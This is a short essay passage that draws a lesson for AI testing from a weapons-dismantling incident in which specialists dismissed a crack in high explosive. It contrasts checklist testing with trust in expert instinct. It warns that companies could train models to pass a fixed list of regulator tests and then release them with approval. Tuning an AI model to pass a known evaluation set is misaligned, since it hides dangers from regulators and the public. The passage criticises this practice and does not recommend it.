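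The older reliance on experts persisted. When workers dismantling a weapon found a crack in its high explosive, they correctly stopped, but specialists called the crack "trivial" and recommended continuing with a procedure that nobody had reviewed.

Either habit could harm AI testing. A tester who asked only an approved list of questions would miss dangers the list left out, while one who trusted expert instinct might dismiss a strange answer that deserved more study. The compliance habit would do more damage in a regulator, because companies could train their models to pass a fixed list of tests and then release them with the government's approval.
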